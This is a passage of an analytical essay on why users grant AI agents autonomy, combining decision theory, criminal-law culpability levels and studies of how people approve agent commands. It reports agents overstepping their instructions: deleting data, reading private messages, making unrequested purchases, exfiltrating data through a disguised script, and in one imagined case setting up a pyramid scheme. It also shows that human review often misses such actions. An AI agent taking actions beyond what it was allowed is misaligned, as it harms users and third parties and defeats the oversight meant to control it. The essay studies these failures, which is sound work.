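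Agent users can go wrong in the same way. If a failure would lose $5,000 and the true chance of one is 1% a month, the expected loss is $50 a month. A user who would gain $40 a month but estimates the chance at 0.5% expects to lose $25, and lets the agent act alone. Another who would gain $100 but estimates the chance at 2.5% expects to lose $125, and refuses. Both decide wrongly, because the true expected loss is more than the first user gains and less than the second would have gained.

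Goeree and Offerman found that the more uncertain the common value is, the less reliably an auction awards the object to the bidder who values it most. With no uncertainty, that bidder wins. With enough to swamp the private values, the auction does no better than a random draw. A similar calculation gives a rough idea of how much of a user's unusual permissiveness is error. If real differences between users and errors in their estimates are independent, normally distributed and equally large, error accounts for half of it on average. If errors are typically twice as large as real differences, the share is 80%. We can't tell from one user's setting which case applies, because that depends on how much real differences and errors vary across the whole population.

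People can also misjudge a risk by copying someone who tolerates more of it. In *Consider Others' Cost Tolerances*, the blogger nomagicpill imagines a woman who joins a dive to the wreck of the *Titanic*. She would accept a 0.1% risk of death, and she assumes the dive is about that safe because the company's chief executive is going too. But he accepts a much higher risk, and the vessel implodes. An agent user who copies a bold colleague's settings may make the same mistake, since the colleague may have better backups or care less about the loss.

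### Two ways for self-interest to go wrong

In the 2013 version of their footnote on self-interested actors, Bostrom and colleagues write that such actors can make the wrong decision for the common good either because their own interests diverge from it or because they overestimate what they will gain.

The user who ignores $15,000 of external loss is an example of divergence. They correctly expect to gain $50 a month, but the group as a whole loses $100. If the user believed the chance of failure was 1% when it was really 3%, they would still expect to gain $50 a month but would lose $50 on average, and other people would lose $450. If this user learned the true figure, they would stop out of self-interest alone.

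When a user's interests diverge from other people's, correcting the user's error about a risk can leave those people worse off. A user who believes the chance is 2.5% expects to lose $125 a month and declines. If they learn it is really 1%, they will grant the permission and expose other people to an expected loss of $150 a month.

People's stated reasons may not show whether they acted from self-interest or from a different judgement. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that some vetoes in the United Nations Security Council reflect national interests, while others may reflect different judgements about the common good. Governments often appeal to the common good in either case. The United States, for instance, defended its 2011 veto of a resolution condemning Israeli settlements by arguing that the resolution would impede peace talks. Similarly, a user who cared little about colleagues' data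 could say afterwards that the agent had seemed safe.

### From risk appetite to intent

None of these users wanted anyone to suffer a loss. To separate people who accept a risk of harm from those who want the harm, it helps to borrow a scale from criminal law. The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that many US states have drawn on, defines four levels of culpability in section 2.02. They depend on the person's state of mind about the harm:

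| Level | State of mind | Equivalent among agent users |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Unaware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, but should be aware of it | Failed to see the danger |
| Recklessness | Aware of such a risk and consciously disregards it | Saw the danger and accepted it |
| Knowledge | Aware that the harm is practically certain | Expected the harm as a side effect |
| Purpose | Has the harm as a conscious aim | Wanted the harm |

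Negligence corresponds to misjudging the probability of harm. A reckless person knows about the risk but gives it too little weight or ignores other people's losses. Knowledge would apply to someone who tells an agent to free space on a shared drive, aware that this will destroy a colleague's only copy of a project, even though they don't want that to happen.

The match is imperfect because, in law, negligence and recklessness both require a gross deviation from how a reasonable or law-abiding person would behave. Someone who estimates a 1% risk at 0.8% has made an error but hasn't been negligent in this sense. A large risk appetite isn't reckless if the risk is justified, which depends partly on the purpose of the action. Clatterbuck and colleagues similarly argue that some drivers are reasonably more cautious than others, but that driving 30 miles per hour over the speed limit is not a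 reasonable difference in attitude.

Three invented users show how the scale works. The treasurer of a sports club gives an agent full access to the club's email and tells it to "sort out the overdue fees", without considering what could go wrong. The agent emails all the members a list of everyone who owes money. The treasurer wasn't reckless, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk. They were negligent only if they should have seen a substantial risk and missing it was a gross failure of care.

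That can be hard to establish when agents behave unpredictably. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later discovers it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme and hired people to run it. Krook argues the user would not be liable under a traditional legal analysis, because they never intended a crime. But a misdirected email is much easier to foresee than a pyramid scheme, and as such accidents become better known, users will find it harder to say they could not have expected them.

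The second user is a programmer who has twice seen an agent delete the wrong records in a test copy of a database. With a deadline approaching, the programmer lets it work unsupervised on the live database, and it deletes customers' orders. This is much closer to recklessness, because the programmer knew about the specific danger. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability and generative AI, describes a similar real case, *People v. Knoller*. Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs in a San Francisco apartment building. In about 30 incidents, the dogs threatened people or other dogs or were out of control, and people repeatedly warned her about them. She still walked them unmuzzled through the building, and they killed a neighbour. The California Supreme Court held that implied malice, the mental state needed for her murder charge, requires awareness of endangering another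 person's life, but not a wish to kill.

A user who has clicked through one general warning was warned far less than Knoller was. Even knowing about a danger may not be enough for a conviction. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto, arguing that executives had known about the car's fuel tank flaw, but the jury acquitted the company.

Suppose the programmer had avoided reading the test results because they suspected the agent was unsafe. Their low estimate of the risk would then be partly a choice, so neither error nor appetite for risk alone would describe it. Just Security calls deliberately avoiding such facts "willful blindness", and says prosecutors can sometimes use it to prove a guilty state of mind. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person counts as knowing that a fact exists if they are aware of a high probability that it does, unless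 they actually believe it doesn't.

The third user tells an agent to send a neighbour abusive messages every day from new accounts. The user's aim is to cause harm, so this is a case of purpose, and Krook considers such cases legally straightforward even if the user leaves every step to the agent. If the user instead approved each message individually, the agent would have almost no autonomy, but the user's intent would be the same. A permissive setting lets them harass more people with less effort, but it isn't what makes the act malicious.

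Malicious users can misjudge their agents too, so one user can have different states of mind about different harms. If the agent also published the neighbour's medical records, which the user had neither requested nor expected, the user would have sent the messages purposely but perhaps exposed the records only negligently. The *Model Penal Code* allows for this by applying its test to each element of an offence separately. Krook likewise notes that a user who orders one crime may not be liable for an unrelated one that they neither intended nor foresaw.

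## Why the same permission setting can come from either cause

A permission setting doesn't show whether the user misjudged the risk or accepted it. The rule for granting autonomy multiplies the estimated chance of failure by the weight the user puts on risk, so a low estimate has the same effect as a low weight. A court can work out what a defendant knew and wanted from testimony, messages and past warnings, but the company that makes an agent, or a colleague who shares a database with the user, often sees only the setting.

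In the running example, autonomy is worth $100 a month, a failure costs $5,000, and the true chance of failure is 1% a month. User A has a weight of 1 and knows the true chance. User B is more cautious, with a weight of 3, but believes the chance is a third of 1%.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on risk | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated chance | 1% | 0.33% |
| Weighted loss | $50 | $50 |
| Grants autonomy? | Yes | Yes |
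| Weighted loss at the true 1% | $50 | $150 |
| After learning the true chance | Keeps the permission | Withdraws it |

Watching the two users for longer wouldn't necessarily show which cause applies to which. If only the benefit changed, both would keep the permission as long as the benefit was more than $50 a month. If only the possible loss grew, both would withdraw the permission once the loss passed $10,000. Any user whose weight times estimate comes to 1% would do the same, such as someone with a weight of 2 and an estimate of 0.5%. A user with a weight of 3 who knows the true chance but counts only a third of the loss would also have a threshold of $50.

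### What choices alone can reveal

Economists have the same problem when they try to infer people's preferences from their choices. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) explains that when outcomes are uncertain, many combinations of preferences and beliefs fit the same choices. Researchers usually get around this by assuming that people know the true odds. Under that assumption, they would conclude that user B had a weight of 1, like A, and miss B's mistake. If they instead assumed that everyone had a weight of 3, they would conclude that A had underestimated the risk.

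Manski illustrates the problem with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness. But a selfish proposer may also offer half for fear of rejection. Manski works out the best offer for six types of proposer, who differ in what they want and in how likely they think each offer is to succeed. With $12 to divide, the offers are:

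| Proposer's belief about acceptance | Selfish proposer | Fair-minded proposer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for an offer of nothing, rising to 100% for half | $3 | $6 |
| 0% for an offer of nothing, rising to 100% for half | $6 | $6 |
| 0% for an offer of nothing, rising to 100% only for the whole sum | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types offer exactly half, and two of those four are selfish.

Manski finds it implausible that people generally know the true odds, because they have to learn them from limited data, as economists do, and economists often can't learn them that way. Agent users are probably in no better position, since most have seen only their own sessions.

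Common values are just as hard to tell from private ones. *Nonparametric Tests for Common Values in First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Haile, Hong and Shum, 2004) reports a 1996 result by Laffont and Vuong that for any auction model with common values, some model with private values produces the same bids, so the bids alone can't show which kind of value is involved. But Laffont and Vuong didn't consider variation in the number of bidders, and Haile, Hong and Shum base a test on that variation.

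With a common value, rational bidders allow for the winner's curse, so the more rivals they have, the less they expect the object to be worth if they win. With a private value, the number of rivals doesn't affect that expectation. Haile and colleagues use auction theory to calculate what each bidder must have expected the object to be worth, then compare those values between small and large auctions. They can't compare the bids directly, because competition changes how aggressively people bid whether values are common or private. In US Forest Service timber auctions, they found no evidence of common values where buyers paid per unit of timber. The evidence was mixed where buyers paid a lump sum, which had seemed more likely to involve common values.

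A similar test for agent users would compare teams of different sizes that share a system. If team members differed only in their estimates, rational members of larger teams would be more reluctant to grant a permission, whereas team size would make no difference if they differed only in what they wanted. But Haile and colleagues have to assume that bidders follow the equilibrium strategy, which they admit is "not an innocuous assumption". The assumption is even more doubtful for agent users, because most participants in the laboratory experiments on voting and auctions failed to reason this way. Users who take their own estimates at face value would behave the same whatever the team's size, so their errors would look like differences in what they want.

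Repeated choices can reveal some errors. Liang (2016) studies how an analyst could tell whether inconsistent choices come from slips or from several preferences. The analyst looks for the smallest number of preferences that leaves few choices unexplained, and Liang shows that this recovers the true number with high probability. This method could help identify a user who usually checks every command and occasionally clicks the wrong button. It wouldn't reveal user B's error, because user B underestimates the risk every time and so behaves consistently.

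A and B would behave differently if both knew the odds. A would want at least $50 to accept a bet with a published 1% chance of losing $5,000, and B would want at least $150. Researchers could therefore use simple bets to measure each user's weight, then work out that user's estimate from their permission setting. This works only if the bets measure weights accurately.

### Whether measured risk appetite is partly error

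Researchers often measure risk appetite with a list of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, as Holt and Laury did. In *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability* (2016), Andersson, Holm and colleagues argue that careless answers can distort the result. Several earlier studies had found that people with lower cognitive ability were more risk averse, but Andersson and colleagues suspected that these people were just making more mistakes.

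*Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* (Andersson, Tyran and colleagues, 2013), the working paper behind the article, explains this with two imaginary people, Ann and Beth. They have the same attitude to risk, but Beth sometimes chooses at random. On one list of ten choices, someone who cared only about the average payout would choose the safer lottery twice and the riskier one eight times. Beth can therefore err towards safety on eight choices but towards risk on only two. If she answers at random a fifth of the time, she will choose the safer lottery 2.6 times on average and seem slightly risk averse. On a list where she should usually choose the safer lottery, answering at random makes her seem more willing to take risks than she is.

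Andersson and colleagues gave two such lists to people from the general Danish population. On the first, people with higher scores on an intelligence test made fewer safe choices (a correlation of −0.085 among 1,611 people). On the second, they made more safe choices (0.129 among 1,040 people). Both correlations are small, but a real link between ability and risk appetite should have had the same sign on both lists. When the researchers allowed for some people making more mistakes than others, the link disappeared.

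Permission menus could mislead an observer about a user's appetite for risk. A user who would choose OpenClaw's strictest setting after careful thought can only err by choosing a looser one, so any mistake will look like a greater appetite for risk. If someone would choose the loosest setting after the same thought, any mistake will look like caution.

Oprea (2024) makes a broader claim in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*. Participants said how much they would pay for sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 boxes with $25 in each and 10 empty ones. In the lottery version, they got the contents of one box chosen at random. In the "mirror" version, they were certain to get the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 in this example. A mirror involves no risk, so valuing this one at anything other than $22.50 is a mistake.

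People usually pay less than the average payout for likely gains and more than the average payout for unlikely ones. Oprea's participants did this with both the lotteries and the mirrors, and those who deviated most on the mirrors tended to deviate most on the lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what researchers interpret as attitudes to risk comes from the difficulty of working out what a complicated option is worth. If so, a user who seems to have a weight of 3 may just be bad at combining odds and losses.

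Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu reanalysed the data and argued that the experiment had confused its participants, a case Simonsohn summarised on the blog Data Colada. Three-quarters of the participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the median valuation of the mirrors was correct, while the lotteries still showed the usual pattern. About 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Confusion alone could produce the pattern, because confused people tend to give answers near the middle of the scale, which is too high for something worth $2.50 and too low for something worth $22.50.

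Oprea (2025) replies in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, whose error rates fell sharply as they answered them. Even among those who made no errors, the average valuation of the mirrors was wrong in the usual direction, and mistakes on mirrors still predicted behaviour on lotteries. Both sides' figures can be right, because if just over half of the careful participants valued a mirror correctly and most of the others erred in the same direction, the median would be correct even though the average was wrong.

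In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts Oprea's basic finding but not the conclusion. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, who described these patterns in their prospect theory, never claimed that they were rational or limited to risky choices. According to Wakker, finding them in riskless tasks supports the theory. Oprea uses "preference" only for what a person would rationally want, whereas economists usually use it for whatever people consistently choose. The difference matters for agent users because someone can have a stable but unreasonable attitude to risk, and telling them the odds won't necessarily change it.

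*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, covered more than 4,000 participants and 74,000 decisions. People showed similar patterns of choice in risky and riskless tasks, mainly because they mistook the riskless tasks for risky ones. When the researchers made the absence of risk clearer, or looked only at people who had understood the task, the pattern became much weaker in the riskless tasks but stayed strong in the risky ones. This suggests that most of the caution people show in simple bets is a real attitude to risk. However, the comprehension checks missed many objectively wrong choices, so a user who passes a quiz about an agent's risks could still choose badly.

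Even if these attitudes are real, bets may measure them too imprecisely to reveal a user's estimate. If the bets showed only that user B's weight was between 1 and 3, B's estimate could be anywhere from 1%, which is correct, to 0.33%, which is far too low. *Decisions Under Uncertainty as Bayesian Inference on Choice Options* describes a model in which people combine imprecise impressions of odds and rewards with what they already expect. In the model, this alone produces patterns that look like attitudes to risk, which makes it even harder to separate misjudged risk from a greater appetite for it.

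### Users who still disagree after sharing all the evidence

Sharing information might show which cause is at work, because users with the same evidence should reach the same estimate of the risk. Any remaining difference in their settings would then come from their weights, their benefits or the losses they count. A theorem by Robert Aumann, which Bostrom and colleagues discuss, supports this under strict conditions. Rational people can't disagree about a probability if they have the same prior beliefs (what they believed before seeing any evidence) and common knowledge of each other's conclusions and rationality. Common knowledge means that everyone knows these things, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. If a colleague with the same prior reaches a higher estimate, they must have seen something worrying, so their estimate is evidence too.

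Bostrom and colleagues doubt that the theorem applies to real disagreements, especially because people rarely have the same priors. They add that people often still disagree after thorough briefing and discussion.

Suppose two users both have a weight of 1, so each would grant the permission if they thought the monthly chance of failure was below 2%. Before trying the agent, the optimist expects a 0.5% chance, as confidently as if they had seen one failure in 200 months. The pessimist expects 5%, as if they had seen five failures in 100 months. Both then study the same record, which shows one failure in 100 months. A standard way to apply Bayes' rule is to add this real record to each user's imaginary one. The optimist now has two failures in 300 months, or 0.67%, and grants the permission. The pessimist has six in 200, or 3%, and refuses.

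Both users have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, and their risk appetite is identical. But they can't both be right about the odds, so at least one has made an estimation error without being careless. A longer record would bring their estimates closer. After 1,000 months with 10 failures, the estimates would be 0.92% and 1.36%, and both users would grant the permission. However, developers keep changing their agents, so by the time such a record exists, it may describe a product nobody uses any more.

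### Users who never form an estimate

Other users accept a default or approve a prompt without considering the risk. They behave as if they thought the chance of failure was zero, but they may have no belief about it. They may not have noticed that they were making an important decision, or they may have decided that finding out about the risk wasn't worth the effort.

The second kind of inattention can be reasonable. Bernheim and colleagues distinguish a mistake from an "improvable" choice. Using a shortcut isn't a mistake if the effort it saves outweighs the harm from worse decisions, but the choice is still improvable because someone who could think the problem through more easily would choose better.

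For example, a user with a weight of 1 might think there is a 90% chance that an agent's monthly failure rate is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 4%. The average is 1.3%, which makes the expected loss $65 a month, so the user grants the permission. An hour of research would reveal the true rate, but it costs $100 of the user's time. If the rate turned out to be 4%, the expected loss would be $200 a month, and refusing would save a net $100. At a 10% chance, that makes the research worth $10 a month. The user is right to skip it for a two-month project, when it is worth only $20, but wrong to skip it if the permission will stay on for two years, when it is worth $240.

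A user can also skip the research because they ignore other people's losses. If a failure would cost others another $1,000, the research is worth $14 a month to everyone together but still only $10 to the user. Over eight months, that comes to $112 for everyone and $80 for the user, so a user who counts only their own losses has no reason to spend $100 worth of time on it.

Most people who click through prompts have probably never considered whether they are misjudging the risk or accepting it. To classify them, it helps to ask what they would have done if they had known the true risk. If they would have made the same decision, not knowing made no difference. If they would have decided differently, and could have learned the risk with little effort compared with what was at stake, they made an error. Someone who didn't look because they feared what they would find is closer to willful blindness.

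### Five tests

Researchers can separate the causes better if they change what users know or who bears the losses from failures, or ask users directly what they believe. For each cause, the table shows what to expect from users who have granted sweeping autonomy.

| Test | Underestimates the risk | Has a large risk appetite | Ignores others' losses | Wants the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users the true risk | Often withdraws permission | No change | No change | No change |
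| Ask for their estimate and the highest risk they would accept | Estimate too low, limit often below the true risk | Accurate estimate, high limit | Accurate estimate, lower limit if they had to pay for everything | Probably won't answer honestly |
| Make users pay for all losses | No change if they already counted them | No change if they already counted them | Often withdraws permission | May stop if they expect to be caught |
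| Compare predicted with actual losses | More losses than predicted | About as many as predicted | About as many as predicted, partly borne by others | Harm to others is intended |
| See who changes settings after an incident | Often withdraws permission | Little change | Little change unless they had to pay | Little change unless someone might catch them |

Telling people the true risk should also persuade some users who had overestimated it to grant more autonomy. Settings would become more alike if users' errors were random, while most changes would go in the same direction if users shared a bias. If users differed only in risk appetite, their settings would stay as varied as before. Researchers using this test can mistake people with strong prior beliefs for people with a large risk appetite, because neither group may respond much. Users may also misunderstand a correct figure. A 1% monthly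 risk sounds small, so researchers should also give the 45% chance of a failure over five years. They should send some users an equally serious message without figures, in case a warning alone makes people more careful.

Asking users A and B separately how likely they think failure is and how high a chance of failure they would accept would distinguish them without changing their behaviour. A would answer 1% and 2%, while B would answer 0.33% and 0.67%. The true risk is within A's limit but above B's. Since the early 1990s, economists have increasingly asked people for probabilities in surveys, including their chances of losing their job or becoming a victim of crime. Manski recommends this as a way to avoid guessing what people believe, and suggests letting them give a range if they are unsure. However, a high limit doesn't prove that someone is bold, because they may gain a lot from the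 agent or have good backups. People who have never thought about the risk may also make up both numbers when asked.

Making users pay for all losses shows whether they had been ignoring losses to other people. In the earlier example with $15,000 of external loss, a user who knows the chance of failure is 1% would face an expected loss of $200 a month instead of $50, and would withdraw the permission. But if the same user thought the chance was 0.3%, the expected loss would seem to be $60, and they would keep the permission. Researchers should therefore tell users the true risk before changing who pays.

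Comparing predictions with actual losses requires a large group. At a 1% monthly risk, a single user has an 89% chance of getting through a year without a failure, whether or not they estimated the risk correctly. A thousand users like A would correctly expect ten failures a month, while a thousand like B would expect about three and have about ten. The researchers should also collect predictions from people who refused the permission, because even if a population's estimates are right on average, those who grant the permission will tend to be the ones who underestimated the risk. In a study of permissive users alone, these random errors would look like a shared bias.

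After an incident, users who had underestimated the risk have more reason to change their settings than users who already expected occasional failures. People who heard about the incident are better to study than the person who suffered it, because losing $5,000 can make someone more cautious even if their estimate of the risk was right. They could less easily afford to lose another $5,000. News of an incident can also mislead people, since one failure among thousands of users is little evidence of how often agents fail. If users tighten their settings after a news report and loosen them again a few weeks later, they may have paid more attention to the risk for a while without changing their estimate of it.

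## Evidence that users misjudge what their agents will do

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question whether users perceive their agents' reliability accurately or with a systematic bias. Existing studies mostly record what people approve, how confident they feel and how often agents exceed their instructions, rather than comparing users' predictions with actual failures.

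Such studies can show that people were wrong without showing whether the cause was random error, a shared bias or inattention. The difference matters because only random error fits the unilateralist's curse.

### Dangerous commands that people approve

For its 2026 experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that researchers were evaluating them, but not on which behaviour, and they worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

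Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode's automated check blocked 937, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only six that it had let through. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the check alone.

The experiment is better evidence that users miss danger than the everyday approval rate is. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but if 99% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. A plan explains in words what the agent intends to do, and users may reject one because they want a different design, not because it's dangerous. The contrast suggests that people do object when they read what they're shown, but we can't infer from it how many commands they should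 have refused.

If testers were as likely to overestimate risk as to underestimate it, their errors would mislead only a minority, so such errors can't easily explain why 86% approved a plainly dangerous command. Either most testers weren't reading, or they all expected the prompts to be harmless. Testers also caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop could reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, if they were the ones who had been clicking fastest all along.

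Anthropic was testing a product it sells. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and the result doesn't show how often Anthropic's check would have stopped safe commands.

The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. Someone who noticed the command but didn't care what happened to a test environment would have produced the same result as someone who never read it. The experiment therefore can't measure risk appetite, and it may exaggerate how much people miss on their own computers. But people are usually more careful when they know someone is evaluating them.

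If the figures are even roughly right, many users misjudge how well they check commands, as well as what their agents will do. Someone who thinks they would catch 80% of dangerous commands expects 20% to get through, but at the testers' rate 86% would, so they would wrongly feel safe in a strict setting. By contrast, someone who knows they catch only 5% loses very little protection by turning the prompts off, since 95% of dangerous commands were already getting through.

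### When people expect threats

People do better when they know what to look for, but they still miss threats. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports results from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The data cover more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats. Players knew the game was testing them, yet on average they missed one threat in three.

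The miss rate depended heavily on the command, and players also blocked many safe ones:

| Command | Correct response | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive, such as deleting everything on the machine | Deny | 11.7% |
| Outside the task, such as reading stored cloud passwords | Deny | 35.0% |
| A project script called "analyze" that secretly sends data elsewhere | Deny | 64.7% |
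| Deleting old build files before a new build | Approve | 45% |
| Switching to a company's internal package server | Approve | 59% |

Players made errors more often on some commands than on others, whereas purely random slips would have been spread about evenly. Nearly two-thirds of players approved the "analyze" script, although the agent's log, just above the prompt, showed what it contained. They seem to have shared a bias toward trusting a familiar kind of name. They also shared a tendency to block the internal package server, which made them too cautious.

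Inattention probably explains many of the mistakes on obviously destructive commands. About 7% of players approved everything. If they saw destructive commands as often as other players did, they account for 7 percentage points of the 11.7% error rate on those commands, and the error rate among everyone else was only about 5%.

The 35% of players who let the agent read stored passwords or step outside its task in some similar way are the most likely to have made an error of judgment. Most players refused, and those who didn't may have known less about what the files contained. Such differences in knowledge are enough to produce the unilateralist's curse. If each of four colleagues has a 35% chance of approving such a command and their mistakes are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one will approve it.

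Not every disagreement was a mistake. Nearly 46% of players let the agent read a file of personal shell settings. Wauters points out that this is dangerous only for developers who keep passwords there, as many do.

The players missed 34% of threats even though they were timed, while Anthropic's testers missed 86%. Time pressure therefore doesn't explain the gap, unless the testers felt even more rushed. It may still have affected the players, who improved over the first few commands and then got worse towards the end of a run. Wauters suggests this decline could be due to fatigue or a last-minute attempt to fit in more commands.

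Expectation is a better explanation. A third of the commands in the game were threats, but Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a session that could include dozens of ordinary ones. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search tasks, such as finding weapons in baggage scans. In such experiments, making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%.

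People may miss rare targets because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso and colleagues found that people demanded much more evidence when targets were rare, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from everything else did not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists showed much the same pattern as novices, and time limits made no reliable difference.

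The whole gap between the game and Anthropic's experiment could come from a change in how much evidence people demand before they block a command. Suppose a reviewer catches 66% of threats and wrongly blocks 20% of safe commands. If the same reviewer recognised danger equally well but became so reluctant to refuse that they caught only 13.6% of threats, they would wrongly block about 1% of safe commands under the standard model of such decisions.

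However, searching an image is different from reading a command. Smaller studies in the analysis also tended to report larger effects, so the average may be too high. Anyone who reads a clearly dangerous command should need little further evidence to recognize the danger. Some testers had probably stopped reading because the earlier prompts had all been harmless.

Caruso and colleagues also found that rarity had a larger effect when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. Agent users get similar feedback whenever they approve a command and nothing bad happens, and after repeated harmless prompts they come to expect that the next one will be harmless too.

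Users who stop reading commands before approving them aren't always misjudging the risk. If one command in 1,000 would cause a $5,000 loss, approving commands unread costs $5 each on average, so it makes sense to spend a dollar's worth of time reading each one. If only one in 10,000 would, the average cost is 50 cents, and reading isn't worth the time. These users are therefore misjudging the risk only if they think dangerous commands are rarer than they are. If they do, they are likely to share that bias, because most of them will have seen the same long run of harmless prompts.

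### Inattention people choose and inattention they don't notice

Some people decide not to check AI output, but others may not notice that they have stopped checking. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without looking carefully. One was aware of doing this and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others chose to skip checks when the work was unimportant or they were in a hurry. But one said that when they were really busy, they might not even realise they had stopped thinking, and another noticed the lapse only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

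The users who chose to check less were making roughly the trade-off described in the rule for granting autonomy, but those who didn't notice weren't making a trade-off at all. The same person could do either on different days, so it would be a mistake to sort users permanently into careful, careless and bold.

Incident reports show a similar mixture. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had set the agent to run without approval prompts. In 31, the prompts didn't include enough detail for users to make an informed decision. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" doesn't show what the script does. A few reports involved both problems.

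Like OpenClaw's developers, the paper blames the number of prompts, which can reach hundreds per session. It describes users who turn them off as accepting the risk, which suggests a choice. But incident reports don't show how large those users thought the risk was, or how many people turned the prompts off without any trouble, since people don't file reports when nothing goes wrong. Repeated approvals are just as hard to interpret because they may reflect fatigue rather than preference, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out.

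On a shared system, inattention can look like the unilateralist's curse, because the more colleagues have access, the more likely it is that one of them will approve a disastrous command without reading it. But the mechanism is different. A user who has made an optimistic estimate can correct it by asking why nobody else has gone ahead, but this doesn't work for a user who never made an estimate.

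### Approving more than they asked for

Even people who read a prompt may approve something they never asked for. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 11 actions that the assigned tasks required and seven that were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

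One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, an automated reviewer allowed some actions and sent the rest, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

Participants in the first group approved 40% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 46% in the second group and 67% in the third, where participants had written their own rules. In the third group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, 133 because a participant approved them and 15 because an "allow" rule permitted them. These participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later.

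The 67% isn't quite comparable with the other figures, because participants who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see prompts about it. Of all overreaching actions, whether or not they led to a prompt, 60% went ahead in the rule-writing group and 40% in the group that reviewed everything. Yan assigned some participants to the rule-writing group later, instead of at random, but the result was similar without them.

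| Overreaching action | Approved by people who reviewed every action | Approved by rule-writers who saw a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |

These approvals may have been reasonable. Yan counted any action the assigned task didn't require as overreach, but a user may be glad that the agent thought of calling the airport. A lounge pass is worth $25 to some travellers and nothing to others, and the money in this study wasn't real. The study is therefore a weaker test than Anthropic's of whether people misjudge danger, because approving the command in Anthropic's study was plainly wrong.

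The study offers better evidence that people misjudge how well a permission system protects them. Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, with no reliable difference between groups, but the rule-writers let through 50% more overreaching actions than the people who reviewed everything. Perhaps writing a rule feels protective even when the rule is only "ask me later". If so, the bias is shared, because the design would give anyone who used it the same false impression.

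Company leaders also seem to misjudge what their agents will do. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, yet 65% reported that agents had acted outside their intended scope. The 65% combines 29% who reported a measurable impact on the organisation and 36% who caught the problem before it did material harm.

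At least 59% of the leaders must have reported both confidence and overreach, but the two answers don't contradict each other, because the confidence question covered what agents could access, not how they would behave. An agent that tidies an inbox, for example, needs permission to delete email, and it can use that permission to delete the wrong messages.

In a better comparison from the same survey, only 33% gave agents just the access their tasks required. At least 61% were therefore confident that their agents had no excess access, even though they didn't limit access in this way. This suggests a shared bias towards confidence, but the figures give only a rough measure of it. The 94% includes people who were only "somewhat" confident, and leaders have a reason to sound confident about security they are responsible for. Cequence, which sponsored the survey, sells products that protect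 companies from such failures.

Results from other surveys are mixed. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by Token Security, another vendor, 68% of organisations believed they had strong visibility of their agents, but 82% had agents they hadn't known about. In a different Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 8% of respondents said that agents never exceeded their permissions, and only 16% were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents. This suggests that many leaders know agents exceed their permissions, and that leaders' apparent confidence depends on the survey question.

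### Why good results are a poor guide

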